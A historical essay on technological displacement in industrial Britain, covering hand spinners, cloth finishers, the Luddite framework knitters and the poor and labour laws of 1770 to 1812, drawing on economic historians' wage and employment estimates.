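# Workers displaced by machines in industrial Britain, and the social laws that followed

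## Work, poor relief and labour law before the factories

Between about 1770 and 1911, machines took over work that had supported hundreds of thousands of British households. Women who spun yarn at home lost their trade first, followed by cloth finishers, handloom weavers, labourers who threshed grain by hand and, after 1850, hand bootmakers. Over the same years, Parliament repealed laws that had protected some of these trades and passed new ones on poor relief, factory hours, public health, trade unions, pensions and unemployment insurance. Historians still disagree about how much damage the machines did, how long it lasted and how far it explains the new laws.

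Displacement means the loss of a worker's task or trade to a machine, whether or not the worker finds other work. Technological unemployment means a lack of work caused by a new technology, including too few hours as well as no job at all. This wide definition suits the eighteenth century, when many working people had no single job to lose.

### Making cloth at home

Most textile manufacture around 1770 took place in cottages. Under domestic industry, or the putting-out system, a merchant supplied a household with wool, flax or cotton to spin or weave, then collected the product and paid a piece rate per pound of yarn or length of cloth. The economic historian Joyce Burnette attributes the arrangement to the price of raw materials, which few textile workers could afford. They usually owned their wheels and looms, according to the encyclopedia entry *Putting-Out System*, and had considerable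 control over their hours.

Custom divided the tasks by sex. Women and children spun. Both sexes wove, though men outnumbered women. Men also held the skilled jobs of combing the wool before spinning and dressing the woven cloth, which meant raising its nap and shearing it smooth. In the east Midlands, families knitted on hand-worked machines called frames. Another encyclopedia entry, *Domestic system*, describes houses built there with a large-windowed room at the top to give the knitters daylight.

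Spinners far outnumbered weavers, because one weaver used the yarn of six to ten spinners. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, the historian Benjamin Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, were spinners in 1770. This number is uncertain. He had earlier calculated 1.2 to 1.4 million from fibre supplies and output per spinner. Even on the lower estimate, spinning was probably the largest source of employment outside agriculture.

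William Radcliffe's *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828) describes how this work fitted together in the township where he grew up. In 1770, only six or seven of its fifty or sixty farmers paid their rent from the produce of the land alone. The rest also spun or wove, and the cottagers did nothing else except for a few weeks at harvest. A father at his loom earned from 8 shillings to half a guinea a week, and each son beside him 6 or 8 shillings. Anyone between seven and eighty who could see and move their hands could earn 1 to 3 shillings at the spinning wheel. A cottage with a loom-shop and a small garden cost about two guineas a year at most. (Twelve pence, written *d.*, made a shilling, twenty shillings made a pound, and a guinea was 21 shillings.)

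Radcliffe was about nine in 1770 and wrote nearly sixty years later, by which time he had been a master manufacturer himself, so his picture may be rosier than the place was. His spinning wages do hold up. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, collected more than 2,500 observations of spinners' pay from the late sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, and found that when they worked out earnings from piece rates and output, the vast majority of spinners made 3 to 4*d.* a day. Over a six-day week that is between 1*s.* 6*d.* and 2*s.*

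Estimating a spinner's daily wage requires both the piece rate and her daily output. A scrap of parish paper from Holton in Oxfordshire, dated 1815, shows a spinner getting 6*d.* for each pound of flax. Other accounts suggest that a flax spinner got through about 0.35 pounds a day, which would have earned her 2.1*d.* Many historians had assumed that a woman could spin a pound a day, which would put her daily wage at 6*d.*, nearly three times as much.

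Humphries and Schneider's best single source on spinners' output is a cashbook from the business of Thomas Griggs, an Essex clothier (a merchant who organised cloth-making). It lists payments to 69 named spinners over 32 weeks in 1758 and 1759. One of them, Widow Watson, brought in 63 pounds of yarn in that time, mostly a pound at a visit. Quoted rates could overstate what spinners earned. In another of Griggs's books, the list price hovered around 10*d.* a pound, but he paid just over 7*d.* When trade was slack the clothier cut the rate, and a woman spinning alone in a village had few other buyers. Some spinners retaliated by keeping some of the merchant's fibre.

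Schneider describes spinning as flexible work that women fitted around farm labour and turned to especially in the months when farms had no work to offer. That seems right about the seasons, but the output records suggest that women did more than spin in odd moments between chores. Married women produced at most a quarter less than single women and widows, a much smaller gap than one would expect if wives spun only when their children were asleep.

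Whether a new machine threatened workers depended a lot on who owned it. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, contrasts the West of England, where capitalist employers had long run the wool trade, with the West Riding of Yorkshire, where small clothmakers also farmed pasture. The Yorkshire clothmakers took readily to hand-powered machines such as the early spinning jennies, because these let them get more yarn spun at home. In the West of England, attempts to introduce the same machines caused conflict between masters and workers.

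### The order in which machines arrived

| Work | Machines | When they displaced hand workers |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning | Jenny (1764), water frame (1769), mule (1779) | Cotton from the 1770s, then wool and flax; complete by the 1830s |
| Cloth finishing | Gig mill (raises the nap), shearing frame (cuts it) | Roughly 1800 to 1820 |
| Weaving | Power loom, driven by water or steam | Slowly from the 1780s; in wide use by the 1830s |
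| Threshing | Threshing machine, usually turned by horses | Roughly 1800 to the middle of the century |
| Bootmaking | Sewing and riveting machines | From the 1850s to about 1900 |

The dates for spinning and weaving follow Burnette and Schneider, and those for the other trades are approximate. The first jennies were small enough for a cottage and needed only a person to turn them. The water frame needed a water wheel, so spinning moved from homes to mills.

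A machine in one trade could create work in a neighbouring one, because the two often mechanised decades apart. Cheap machine-spun yarn created so much demand for weavers that Radcliffe called 1788 to 1803 the golden age of their trade. The power loom, which moved weaving into factories too, only came into wide use a generation later.

### Labour law and the vote

The oldest rules still in force in 1770 came from the Statute of Artificers of 1563. Its apprenticeship clause barred anyone from following a craft without first serving seven years as an apprentice. The fine was 40 shillings for every month of illegal work, about a month's income for one of Radcliffe's weavers. In certain trades an employer also had to keep one journeyman, a trained worker on wages, for every three apprentices, which limited how far he could replace grown men with cheap apprentices.

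Under the wage clauses, the authorities were to fix rates each year from local recommendations and proclaim them in every county. The Act also compelled people to work. According to the reference entry *Artificers, statute of*, unmarried people under 30 with craft training could not refuse an employer who asked for them, and unmarried women between 12 and 40 could also be made to serve.

By 1770 much of this law had weakened. Magistrates in some counties kept issuing wage lists into the eighteenth century, though Humphries and Schneider think the later lists served more as minimum rates than as the maximums Parliament had intended. The courts had confined the apprenticeship clause to trades that existed in 1563, so it did not cover newer manufactures such as cotton. It still applied on paper to the old woollen trades, and workers there could cite it as a law Parliament had made for them.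 Parliament repealed the wage clauses in 1813 and the apprenticeship clause in 1814.

Other laws worked against workers. During the eighteenth century Parliament banned combinations, as joint action over wages or conditions was then called, in one trade after another, and in 1799 it banned them in all trades. A worker who left before finishing the agreed term or task committed a crime and could be jailed, while an employer who broke the same contract owed money at most.

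Almost no one affected by these laws could vote to change them. Before 1832, fewer than a tenth of adult men and no women could vote. County voters needed freehold land worth 40 shillings a year, while each borough had its own rule. Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham had no MPs of their own. Workers who objected to a machine could petition, ask magistrates to enforce the old statutes, or riot.

### Parish relief

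The Poor Law was the safeguard against destitution for families without work in England and Wales; Scotland had a separate system. George Boyer, an economic historian at Cornell, dates its basic form to Acts of 1597–98 and 1601. Each parish appointed overseers, who levied a property tax called the poor rate. They were to use this money to set the able-bodied to work, apprentice poor children, and support people too old or ill to support themselves. An Act of 1723 allowed parishes to refuse relief to anyone who would not enter a workhouse, but most paupers continued to receive outdoor relief, meaning support in their own homes.

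Under the Settlement Act of 1662, everyone had one parish of settlement, which was responsible for their poor relief. Any other parish could expel a newcomer within forty days of arrival if the person looked "likely to be chargeable". Adam Smith thought this seriously hindered people from moving to find work. Boyer instead concludes that parishes used the power selectively, against single women, older workers and men with large families. This suggests that the law hindered workers in general less than Smith thought, but many spinners belonged to the groups that parishes turned away. From 1795 a parish could remove only people who applied for relief.

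In Radcliffe's township, hardly anyone received poor relief in 1770, and no one received it for lack of work. The overseer's accounts listed his travelling expenses and weekly allowances for a few people in their seventies and eighties whose eyes or hands had failed. In the grain-growing south, however, farm wages were buying less and less, women's cottage work was shrinking, and more and more able-bodied men were asking the parish for help. The best-known response came in May 1795, when the Berkshire magistrates met at Speenhamland and drew up a scale that guaranteed each household a minimum weekly income, whether or not its head had work. The amount was based on the price of bread and the size of the family. Parishes mostly used such scales in years when food was expensive and dropped them afterwards. Regular payments to labourers with four or more young children lasted longer.

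By 1802–03, between 15 and 23% of the population in the southern grain counties received relief, compared with under 10% in the north. National spending on relief rose from 1.0% of GDP around 1750 to a peak of 2.7% in 1818–20. Most economic historians attribute the regional gap to greater poverty in the south, but Steven King has argued that it reflects different local attitudes to relief. The dispute affects how well relief rolls measure distress, since a generous parish may record as much relief as a poorer one.

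### Measuring wages and unemployment

A real wage is the money wage divided by an index of the prices workers paid. A common way to calculate it for a year, which Humphries and Weisdorf describe in *The Wages of Women in England* (2015), is to multiply the daily wage by 260 days and divide the result by the yearly cost of a fixed basket of goods. The usual basket, which the economic historian Robert Allen devised, supplies 2,500 calories a day plus linen, candles, lamp oil, fuel and an allowance for rent.

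A hypothetical labourer who earns 18*d.* a day makes £19 10*s.* in a year of 260 working days. If the basket costs £13, his income buys 1.5 baskets. Some years later he earns 24*d.* a day, or £26 a year, but the basket now costs £20 16*s.*, so he can buy only 1.25. His real wage has fallen by a sixth even though his money wage has risen by a third.

If he worked 312 days in the later year instead of 260, he would earn £31 4*s.*, which again buys 1.5 baskets. The whole decline disappears, though he has worked 52 more days to buy the same amount. The same two historians point out in *Unreal wages?* (2018) that nobody has good records of how many days labourers worked. By comparing men hired by the day with men hired by the year, they infer a working year of well over 300 days during the Industrial Revolution. They assume that men could move freely between the two kinds of job, so that a year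 of either paid about the same.

Estimates of real wages also depend on which prices are used. Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, separates two calculations that are often confused. To measure living standards, one divides wages by the cost of what workers bought; to measure their share of national income, one divides by the price of everything the country produced, including the cotton cloth it exported at ever lower prices. The two series can diverge for decades. Even for living standards alone, published estimates of real wage growth from 1780 to 1840 range from 12% to 46.5%. The 12% estimate and another of 18% use the same money wages and differ only in the cost-of-living index.

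None of these series counts people without work. Britain had no labour force survey in this period, so there is no national unemployment rate. A modern rate would have fitted the period badly, because a woman who had harvest work in August and, once spinning had gone, nothing in January would have counted as employed or unemployed depending on the week. Wars, bad harvests and trade slumps also threw people out of work, and their effects are hard to separate from those of machines.

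Historians reconstruct this history from other records. For women's work, Schneider relies most on three surveys: the agricultural writer Arthur Young's tours of England around 1770, Frederick Eden's 1797 inquiry into the poor, and the replies of 1,563 parishes to questions from the Poor Law Commission, published in 1834. His earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), takes more than 2,200 observations from similar sources. The surveys cover many places, but most of the people who answered the Commission ran or paid for poor relief rather than received it.

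Parliamentary evidence comes from select committees, which Parliament set up, and royal commissions, which the Crown appointed. Both questioned witnesses and printed the answers, so workers' own accounts survive alongside those of employers with a case to make.

Wage books and accounts are generally more reliable than outside commentators' claims about wages. Humphries and Schneider found that, after allowing for date, fibre and type of worker, wages in the accounts were about a third lower than those the commentators reported. Employers' complaints need the same caution. In 1760 the clothier George Wansey complained that spinners' wages had "strangely advanced" and that he expected to make £100 less than the year before, but his papers show that his profit rose from £521 to £630.

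The census first recorded individual occupations in 1841, when its instructions allowed enumerators to leave out the work of wives and of children who helped their parents. The 1851 returns are fuller, though Burnette notes that they list no occupation for women who appear in farm wage books of the time. For men, the later censuses are much better. Schneider and Vipond (2023) explain in *The Past and Future of Work* that researchers now have the individual returns in digital form and can check whether the workers who lost old jobs were the ones who got the new ones. Researchers cannot use these records to trace what happened to the hand spinners, because that trade had gone by the 1830s.

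## Hand spinners, 1770–1835

A spinner turns loose fibre into yarn by drawing it out into a thin strand, twisting the strand so it holds together, and winding the yarn onto a spindle. At a wheel she made one thread at a time and controlled its thickness with her fingers. Three inventions of the 1760s and 1770s first let a spinner make many threads at once and then controlled the thickness mechanically.

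*After the great inventions* (Maw, 2021) dates James Hargreaves's spinning jenny to the mid-1760s. The machine had a row of spindles and a sliding bar that gripped a strand for each. The spinner turned a wheel with one hand to rotate the spindles and pulled the bar back with the other, which stretched and twisted all the strands at once. When she pushed the bar forward, the spindles wound up the yarn. In *James Ogden on the introduction of machines into the Manchester cotton industry* (1783), Ogden recalls that country people began with twelve-spindle machines, which seemed large at the time. Adults found the posture awkward, but children of nine to twelve managed the jenny easily and brought money into large, poor families. Ogden also thought it freed weavers from the "insolence of spinners", on whom they had depended for yarn.

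Richard Arkwright's water frame stretched the strand with rollers instead of by hand. The strand passed through several pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before, and a rotating arm then continuously twisted the yarn and wound it up. An attendant only had to supply fibre and join broken threads. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes the economist Sydney Chapman, who wrote in 1904 that the jenny only gave the spinner more hands, whereas the water frame replaced her skill. Samuel Crompton's mule combined the jenny and the water frame, and made finer yarn because it pulled the strands more gently. Its rollers fed the strands to spindles on a wheeled carriage, which moved outwards to stretch and twist them and then back to wind up the yarn.

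According to Acemoglu and Johnson, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century. Crompton's mule cut this to 2,000 hours around 1780. A mule with 100 spindles took 1,000 hours around 1790, and power-assisted mules took 300 around 1795. By these figures, one person using a power-assisted mule produced as much as about 170 hand spinners.

The figure of 50,000 hours is too high for 100 pounds of ordinary English yarn. Humphries and Schneider estimate that a full-time cotton spinner made about 2.5 pounds a week. At that rate, 100 pounds took 40 weeks, or 2,400 hours at sixty hours a week. The 50,000 hours probably refer to the very fine yarn that Indian hand spinners made, since a pound of fine yarn contains a much longer thread. The fall to 300 hours may be a fair measure of progress in fine spinning, but it is a poor guide to how many English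 women one mule displaced. Schneider estimates that output per worker rose more than a hundredfold over the longer period from 1760 to 1830.

### The riots of 1779 and the proposed machine tax

Few people could afford a water frame and the mill to house it. In 1780 cotton spinners complained to a parliamentary committee that the jennies belonged to the poor and the "Patent Machines" mostly to the rich.

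Workers had destroyed some jennies earlier in the 1770s. In the autumn of 1779, crowds in Lancashire went from place to place breaking spinning machinery, and wrecked Arkwright's mill at Birkacre, near Chorley. Edward Baines, a nineteenth-century historian of the cotton trade, reports that they spared jennies with about twenty spindles or fewer. If so, the rioters had come to accept small jennies but objected to the large machines that took spinning out of the home. The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari argues that machine-breakers mainly wanted to steer employers away from machines that made skills worthless and required factory discipline, and were less concerned with stopping invention altogether. Baines's report fits this argument, which Schneider and Vipond find persuasive.

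Parliament investigated the distress in Lancashire in 1780 but neither limited the machines nor supported the people who had lost work (Humphries and Schneider, *Stranded spinsters*, 2018). Humphries and Schneider suggest in *Gender Equality, Growth, and How a Technological Trap Destroyed Female Work* (2021) that one reason was cheap yarn, which was raising the earnings of male weavers.

Schneider also mentions a 1780 booklet that proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers, which he thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax. The booklet is probably *An impartial representation of the case of the poor cotton spinners* (1780), a fifteen-page work by W. C. and Ralph Mather that offers Parliament a method of relieving the spinners. Defenders of the machines published too. *Letters on the utility and policy of employing machines to shorten labour* (1780) responded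 to "the late disturbances in Lancashire", and Dorning Rasbotham addressed the cotton workers directly in *Thoughts on the use of machines, in the cotton manufacture* (1780), signing himself "a friend of the poor".

### What spinning was worth to a family

Muldrew (2011), in *‘Th’ancient Distaff’ and ‘Whirling Spindle’*, made the first serious estimate of the size of the spinning workforce. He put it at over a million women and children by 1750, whose pay often made up more than a third of a poor family's income. He also thought that this pay had risen sharply. Robert Allen used those wages to explain why the jenny appeared when and where it did. British spinners had become expensive, so a machine that replaced them was worth inventing. In his series, a spinner earned 8*d.* a day in 1750 and 12*d.* in the early 1770s.

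Humphries and Schneider found nothing like this in their records, where wages average 3.7*d.* in the 1750s and 4.5*d.* in the 1770s. Over the whole period from the late sixteenth century, money wages rose by only about 0.3% a year. Humphries and Schneider attribute this to the spinners' weak position. A merchant who needed more yarn could send wool to more distant villages instead of raising the rate. Griggs, the Essex clothier, used some 400 spinners across 22 parishes. In Suffolk the yarn makers met once a year to agree on a common rate. Parishes also supplied cheap yarn from their workhouses.

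Humphries and Schneider's case is weakest for the 1760s, the decade in which the jenny was invented, because they have only 26 observations from those years. Still, a wage of 12*d.* looks very unlikely, since its only support is a record from one of Arthur Young's tours. If spinners' wages were low, inventors and merchants must have had other reasons to want machines. Humphries and Schneider suggest that hand spinning was slow, that the yarn was uneven, and that machines offered a chance to employ women and children under supervision.

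Spinning mattered to the people who did it, even though it was poorly paid. In the 1770s a casual male labourer earned about 12.4*d.* a day, so in a household with one labourer and one spinner, both working the same number of days, spinning brought in a little over a quarter of the income. A widow or single woman might have no other income. A day's earnings from spinning bought 1.2 times a single adult's daily basket of goods in the 1770s, but only 0.85 of it by the 1790s and about half by the 1810s, though this last figure is based on eight records. Between the 1770s and the 1790s, rising prices reduced what spinners could buy more than falling money wages did.

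Local reports from the 1790s are mixed. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that jennies at Barnstaple and Ottery St Mary in Devon worried the spinners in 1791 but had no noticeable effect on their trade. At Kendal the complaints died down. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire the machines took work from the less skilled women, and the others had to spin finer thread, which took more work, for the same price per pound.

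The eastern counties seem to have done worse. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that earnings there fell to 4*d.* a day, from 7*d.* or 8*d.* forty years earlier. But the East Anglian wages that Humphries and Schneider collected already averaged less than 4*d.* in the 1750s, so nostalgia may have inflated the earlier figure. The loss of work is harder to dismiss. A tract of about 1794, *Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, argues that the men and boys who combed wool might find other jobs, but a labourer's wife in a country parish had only spinning and occasional field work. Where there was no wool, it adds, advising such a woman to put her small children to work was "a mockery of misery".

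### Women's work in 1770, 1797 and 1834

Schneider's article in the journal *Past & Present* (2026) is the first attempt to measure this loss across the country. Schneider went through more than 200 qualitative sources and recorded whether women in each place could find work, what kind of work, and whether the source's author blamed machines for a lack of it.

Around 1770, Arthur Young and his correspondents reported plenty of work for women, and spinning in more than half of the places they described. Frederick Eden's survey of 1797 covers fewer places, and only a handful had little or seasonal work. Work for women was scarcer by 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that answered the Poor Law Commission, 34% (about 530) said that women had little or irregular work, and 19% (about 300) that the work was seasonal. The first two figures overlap because some parishes gave both answers. Another 14% (about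 220) had no work for women at all. The Commission had not asked about spinning, but a number of parishes mentioned its disappearance.

Because Young and the Commission covered different sets of places, Schneider compares the parishes that appear in both. Around 1770 women could find work in all of them, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40% had spinning work. In 1834 none reported spinning, half reported little or irregular work for women, and more than 20% reported seasonal work.

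The seasonal answers make sense, because women had relied on spinning mainly in the months when farms had little work. Once the spinning had gone, they earned nothing in those months, though many would still have had work at harvest.

### Comparing spinning jobs with factory jobs

Schneider compares the jobs the machines created with the hand spinning they replaced. In 1770, hand spinning employed 8% of the British population, nearly all of them women, with some children. In 1851, less than 1% worked in factory jobs that the new technology had directly created, and men and boys held more than half of those jobs. He concludes that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other kinds of work, a figure he seems to get by subtracting only the factory jobs held by women and girls.

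The population grew from under 9 million to nearly 21 million between these dates, so the comparison looks different in numbers of people.

| | 1770 | 1851 |
|---|---|---|
| Population of Britain | About 8.75 million | About 20.8 million |
| Share in hand spinning or the new factory jobs | 8% | Under 1% |
| Number of people | 700,000 | Under 208,000 |
| Women and girls among them | Nearly all, with some boys | Under 104,000 |

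The share of the population in this work fell by a factor of at least eight, while the number of jobs fell by a factor of about three and a half. Population growth explains some of the fall in the share, since 700,000 jobs would have been only 3.4% of the population in 1851. Women's jobs fell further, from nearly 700,000 to about 100,000 at most. Britain would have needed almost 1.7 million jobs in 1851 to give women the same chance of this work as in 1770.

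Neither version counts the unemployed. Few women who were spinning in 1770 were still alive in 1851, and the comparison leaves out everyone who found work in domestic service, dressmaking or any other trade. It shows that the factories could not have re-employed most of the spinners. Schneider relies on the replies of 1834 to judge whether other employers did.

His estimate of the starting number has also changed. In May 2023 the working paper *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* gave "up to 20% of women and children". Later that year Schneider and Vipond gave up to 10% of the population, and by February 2024 the abstract of the first paper gave up to 8%. The earliest estimate is higher even when converted to a share of the whole population. If women and children made up two-thirds of the population, 20% of them would be about 13% of everyone, or well over a million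 people. Part-time work may explain some of the gap, since Humphries and Schneider had used the 20% figure, for 1750, to count anyone who spun for at least part of the year. Even the more cautious 8% leaves far more spinners than factory jobs.

The location of the mills made the shortage worse. Women had spun in villages all over Britain, but the early mills stood beside rivers in places such as the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, and later ones clustered in towns. Humphries and Schneider estimate that mill wages in the 1790s were about twice what hand spinners had usually earned. Even so, mill owners had trouble finding workers, because they needed many women and children but few men, and a family could hardly move to a place where the father had no job. Many owners took on orphans from the parishes instead.

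### Other explanations for the lack of work

Roughly a tenth of the parishes in England and Wales replied in 1834, and they were not a random sample, because parishes with high relief costs had more reason to answer. The percentages also count each parish once, whether it had two hundred inhabitants or twenty thousand, so they do not measure the share of women without work. Comparing the same parishes at both dates corrects for the difference in coverage between the surveys, but not for other changes in those parishes over the sixty years between.

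Enclosure turned common land into private, fenced holdings. The introduction to Ivy Pinchbeck's *Women Workers and the Industrial Revolution, 1750–1850* describes how this deprived women of grazing, small plots and firewood, and made them depend on farm wages in areas with little farm work. Humphries and Schneider agree that grain farms were hiring fewer people just as spinning declined. After the wars with France ended in 1815, grain prices fell, farmers hired even fewer people, and discharged soldiers competed for the remaining jobs.

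Machines ended hand spinning while Britain was making more yarn than ever, so farming cannot explain its disappearance. But farming could explain much of why women who could no longer spin found so little other work. The dates do not settle whether it does. Eden found few shortages of work in 1797, when cotton spinning had already moved into mills, and the worst reports came in 1834, after both the mechanisation of wool and flax and the slump in farming.

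The loss of spinning may not explain the whole shortage of women's work. Half of the matched parishes had too little work for women in 1834, but Young recorded spinning in only a little over 40% of them. Either Young missed some spinners, which is quite possible, or a few parishes ran short of women's work for other reasons. A better test would compare parishes that lost spinning with parishes that had the same kind of farming but never had much spinning. On the current evidence, the loss of spinning probably explains most of the seasonal gap in women's work, but the parishes with no work for women at any time of year must have lost farm jobs as well.

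### Did weaving absorb the spinners?

The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond took a more hopeful view of the cotton districts. In a 1919 passage quoted by Acemoglu and Johnson, the Hammonds say that workers stopped attacking spinning machines after 1779 because growing trade "soon absorbed" anyone the machines displaced, mostly into weaving. Allen's *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* supports this in part, finding that cheap factory yarn greatly increased the demand for handloom weavers in the 1780s. People could learn weaving quickly and do it at home, and according to Acemoglu and Johnson many former spinners became weavers. A Lancashire woman who lost her spinning work might take up a loom herself or benefit from her husband's better pay.

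Weaving is much less likely to have absorbed the spinners of the whole country. One weaver had used the yarn of six to ten spinners, so 700,000 spinners would have supplied roughly 70,000 to 120,000 weavers around 1770. To employ all the spinners as well, weaving would have needed seven to eleven times as many workers. Its growth was also concentrated in the northern textile districts, so it did not help spinners elsewhere, such as labourers' wives in Essex.

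The Hammonds were not always optimistic. Schneider and Vipond point out that the Hammonds, in their 1920 work, emphasised how unemployment concentrated in particular regions, and argued that a job loss that looks temporary in hindsight could still do lasting harm. The best-known optimist, J. H. Clapham, claimed in 1926, without giving evidence, that other kinds of cottage work had replaced spinning and that only some widows and others who lived by spinning had suffered badly. Later contributors to the debate over living standards mostly discussed unemployment among men, and so left out the spinners.

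### Did women choose to leave paid work?

Some economists explain the decline in women's paid work as a choice. They argue that as men's wages rose, families could afford to live on one income, so wives gave up their jobs to look after the home, and children went to school instead of work.

The order of events is a problem for the view that women chose to stay at home. Humphries and Schneider argue that most of the spinning had gone before men's earnings rose substantially, so families came to depend on a single wage that could not support them. Many had to ask the parish for help. The replies of 1834 support this argument because they describe a shortage of work. An overseer who thought that women preferred to stay at home is unlikely to have written that there was nothing for them to do, although one who had to justify a high poor rate might have exaggerated. Choice may well be a better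 explanation for the second half of the nineteenth century, when men's pay was higher.

Humphries and Schneider think the loss of spinning helped to establish the male breadwinner family, in which a husband earned the money and his wife did the unpaid work. They think people came to regard this arrangement as respectable only after it had been forced on them. Schneider goes further and says the loss was probably an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. His evidence is much stronger for the years up to 1834 than for the next century and a half, when men's wages, employers' rules against married women and the growth of other industries all affected whether women worked for pay.

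## Cloth finishers, framework knitters and the Luddites, 1802–1817

Unlike hand spinners, who worked at home in thousands of villages and had no union, the men who finished woollen cloth worked together in workshops and had one of the strongest craft unions outside London. When machines threatened their trade, they fought back in the courts and in Parliament, and in 1802 and 1812 they also turned to arson and machine-breaking.

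Their attacks of 1812 were part of Luddism, a movement named after Ned Ludd. According to the story in Randall's *Engines of Mischief* (2006), Ludd was an apprentice knitter in Nottinghamshire who, when told to "square his needles", meaning adjust his knitting frame, flattened the workings with a hammer. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire used the name first, although no new invention had taken over their work. The Yorkshire cloth finishers adopted it a few months later in their fight against machines that did the same work as they did.

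### Gig mills and shearing frames

Cloth finishers were called croppers in Yorkshire and shearmen in the West of England. They raised the nap, the loose surface fibres of the cloth, and cut it level with heavy hand shears. A writer of the period, reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *Cloth Dressers*, mentioned the high wages of a good cropper but thought most croppers idle and drunken, and suggested that their unreliability had prompted the invention of machines for both tasks, the gig mill and the shearing frame. This is a poor explanation for the gig mill, since London clothworkers were already complaining about it under Charles I, as *The Industrial Revolution* notes.

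In April 1802 two clothiers at Warminster in Wiltshire brought in gig mills. The strike that followed spread from mill to mill, according to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, and strikers or their supporters sent threatening letters, cut down trees and set fire to clothiers' farm property. John Jones, who owned a new six-storey factory at Staverton, responded by asking for soldiers and installing shearing frames. A crowd attacked the factory, but armed guards limited the damage to broken windows. Elsewhere, shearmen's wages rose in some places for a time, and all but the keenest innovators did without the machines for several years. According to an 1816 petition quoted in Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952), Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but their number was now "Increasing Every Day".

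### The appeal to old statutes

The shearmen also believed the law was on their side. An Act of 1551–52 had banned gig mills, and the apprenticeship rule of 1563 still applied to the wool trades. Strict enforcement would have caused havoc, because people could learn weaving in two or three years and many good weavers had never served the required seven. One witness told Parliament that nine-tenths of the workmen would lose their jobs. In 1803 Parliament suspended prosecutions under the woollen statutes until it had time to consider them, and then kept renewing the suspension. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Henry Petty admitted to the Commons in March 1806 that these temporary measures had not lessened the irritation. The House then appointed a select committee.

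Cloth-workers and shearmen from five counties chose Randle Jackson to speak for them and later published his speech as a 79-page pamphlet, *The speech of Randle Jackson, Esq* (1806). Small Yorkshire clothmakers, who feared factories would turn them into wage workers, also petitioned Parliament to keep the apprenticeship rule and an old limit on the number of looms under one roof.

The committee disagreed with them. Its *Report from the Committee on the state of the woollen manufacture* (1806) credits machinery with much of the growth in British exports. It also uses figures to answer the clothmakers' fears about factories. The newer factories around Leeds and the older ones near Halifax and Huddersfield together made at most 8,000 pieces of cloth a year, under 2% of the roughly 466,000 made in the West Riding in 1805. The committee added that a law against factories would have been wrong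 even if the small masters had been in decline, because every man had a right to employ his capital "according to his own discretion".

The figures might have reassured weavers, but not croppers, who finished the cloth. A family could weave a piece by hand at home and sell it to a merchant, who then finished it by machine.

Parliament repealed the woollen statutes in 1809, and in 1813 and 1814 it repealed the wage and apprenticeship rules of 1563 for the other trades.

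### What the framework knitters wanted

The stocking frame was about two hundred years old in 1811. Merchants called hosiers ran the trade on the putting-out system. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent every week, whether or not they had work.

Demand for stockings was falling, and piece rates fell with it. During the boom of the previous decade, people from outside the trade had bought frames to rent out, which brought in more knitters than the trade could support. Employers also took on women and "colts", men who had not served an apprenticeship. Knitters were angriest about "cut-ups", stockings cut from a flat sheet of knitted cloth and sewn together instead of being shaped on the frame in the traditional way. They said these cheap stockings would ruin the trade's reputation.

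Cut-ups were made on wide frames, which knitters had long used for pantaloons without dispute. The Duke of Newcastle, the county's lord lieutenant, thought the wide frame was a new machine that let employers replace men with women. The frame was not new, but it did take less skill to work. In that sense the knitters also faced displacement, though by cheaper workers and a cheaper product rather than by a machine that could knit without them. The *Nottingham Review* reported in December 1811 that men were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because of the poor goods made on them.

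Most knitters had little to fall back on. Roberts (2017) shows in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters* that a skilled man could earn nearly £1 a week in good times, but about two-thirds of knitters worked in the coarser branches, where earnings were little more than a third of that. According to a letter from Nottingham in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest*, a fifth of frame workers in many places were out of work before the attacks began. The trade war with France and the United States had closed export markets, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were bad.

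A charter from Charles II allowed the framework knitters' company to destroy frames that made fraudulent goods. In the late 1770s, a generation before the Luddites, the knitters asked Parliament to regulate wages and apprenticeship. When their bill failed, rioters destroyed some 300 frames belonging to Samuel Need, a hosier who had given evidence against it.

### Frame-breaking and the knitters' bill

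At the start of the 1811 campaign, knitters in the village of Arnold went into workshops and removed the jack-wires from frames that made cut-ups, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. Griffin adds that they left the wires in churches as security for the hosiers' good behaviour. On 11 March knitters from the villages demonstrated in Nottingham, and that night a crowd broke fifty or sixty frames at Arnold. At a public meeting about two weeks later, the hosiers condemned the attacks and recommended that the trade pay the old prices for properly made stockings. The attacks largely stopped for the summer.

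The attacks resumed in the autumn, when trade worsened and the agreement fell apart. On 10 November a party attacked the house of a hosier named Hollingworth at Bulwell. The defenders shot one man dead, but the others broke in and smashed the furniture and the wide frames, leaving the standard frames alone. Later attackers also broke other frames if their owners paid below the agreed rates, including some that women worked.

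Roberts counts 151 incidents in the two main phases, March to April 1811 and October 1811 to February 1812, all but 27 of them in Nottinghamshire. Nearly a quarter involved something other than frame-breaking, such as arson or threatening letters. Estimates of frames broken range from over 800, in Knitting Together's *Luddite frame breaking*, to about 1,000.

In the spring of 1812 the knitters went back to Parliament. A committee led by Gravener Henson, a Nottingham knitter, collected more than 10,000 signatures in a few days, according to Randall. Support was weaker in the villages, where most of the attacks had taken place. Roberts found 2,629 signatures from the town of Nottingham and only 2,078 from the rest of the county, although about three-quarters of the county's frames were outside the town.

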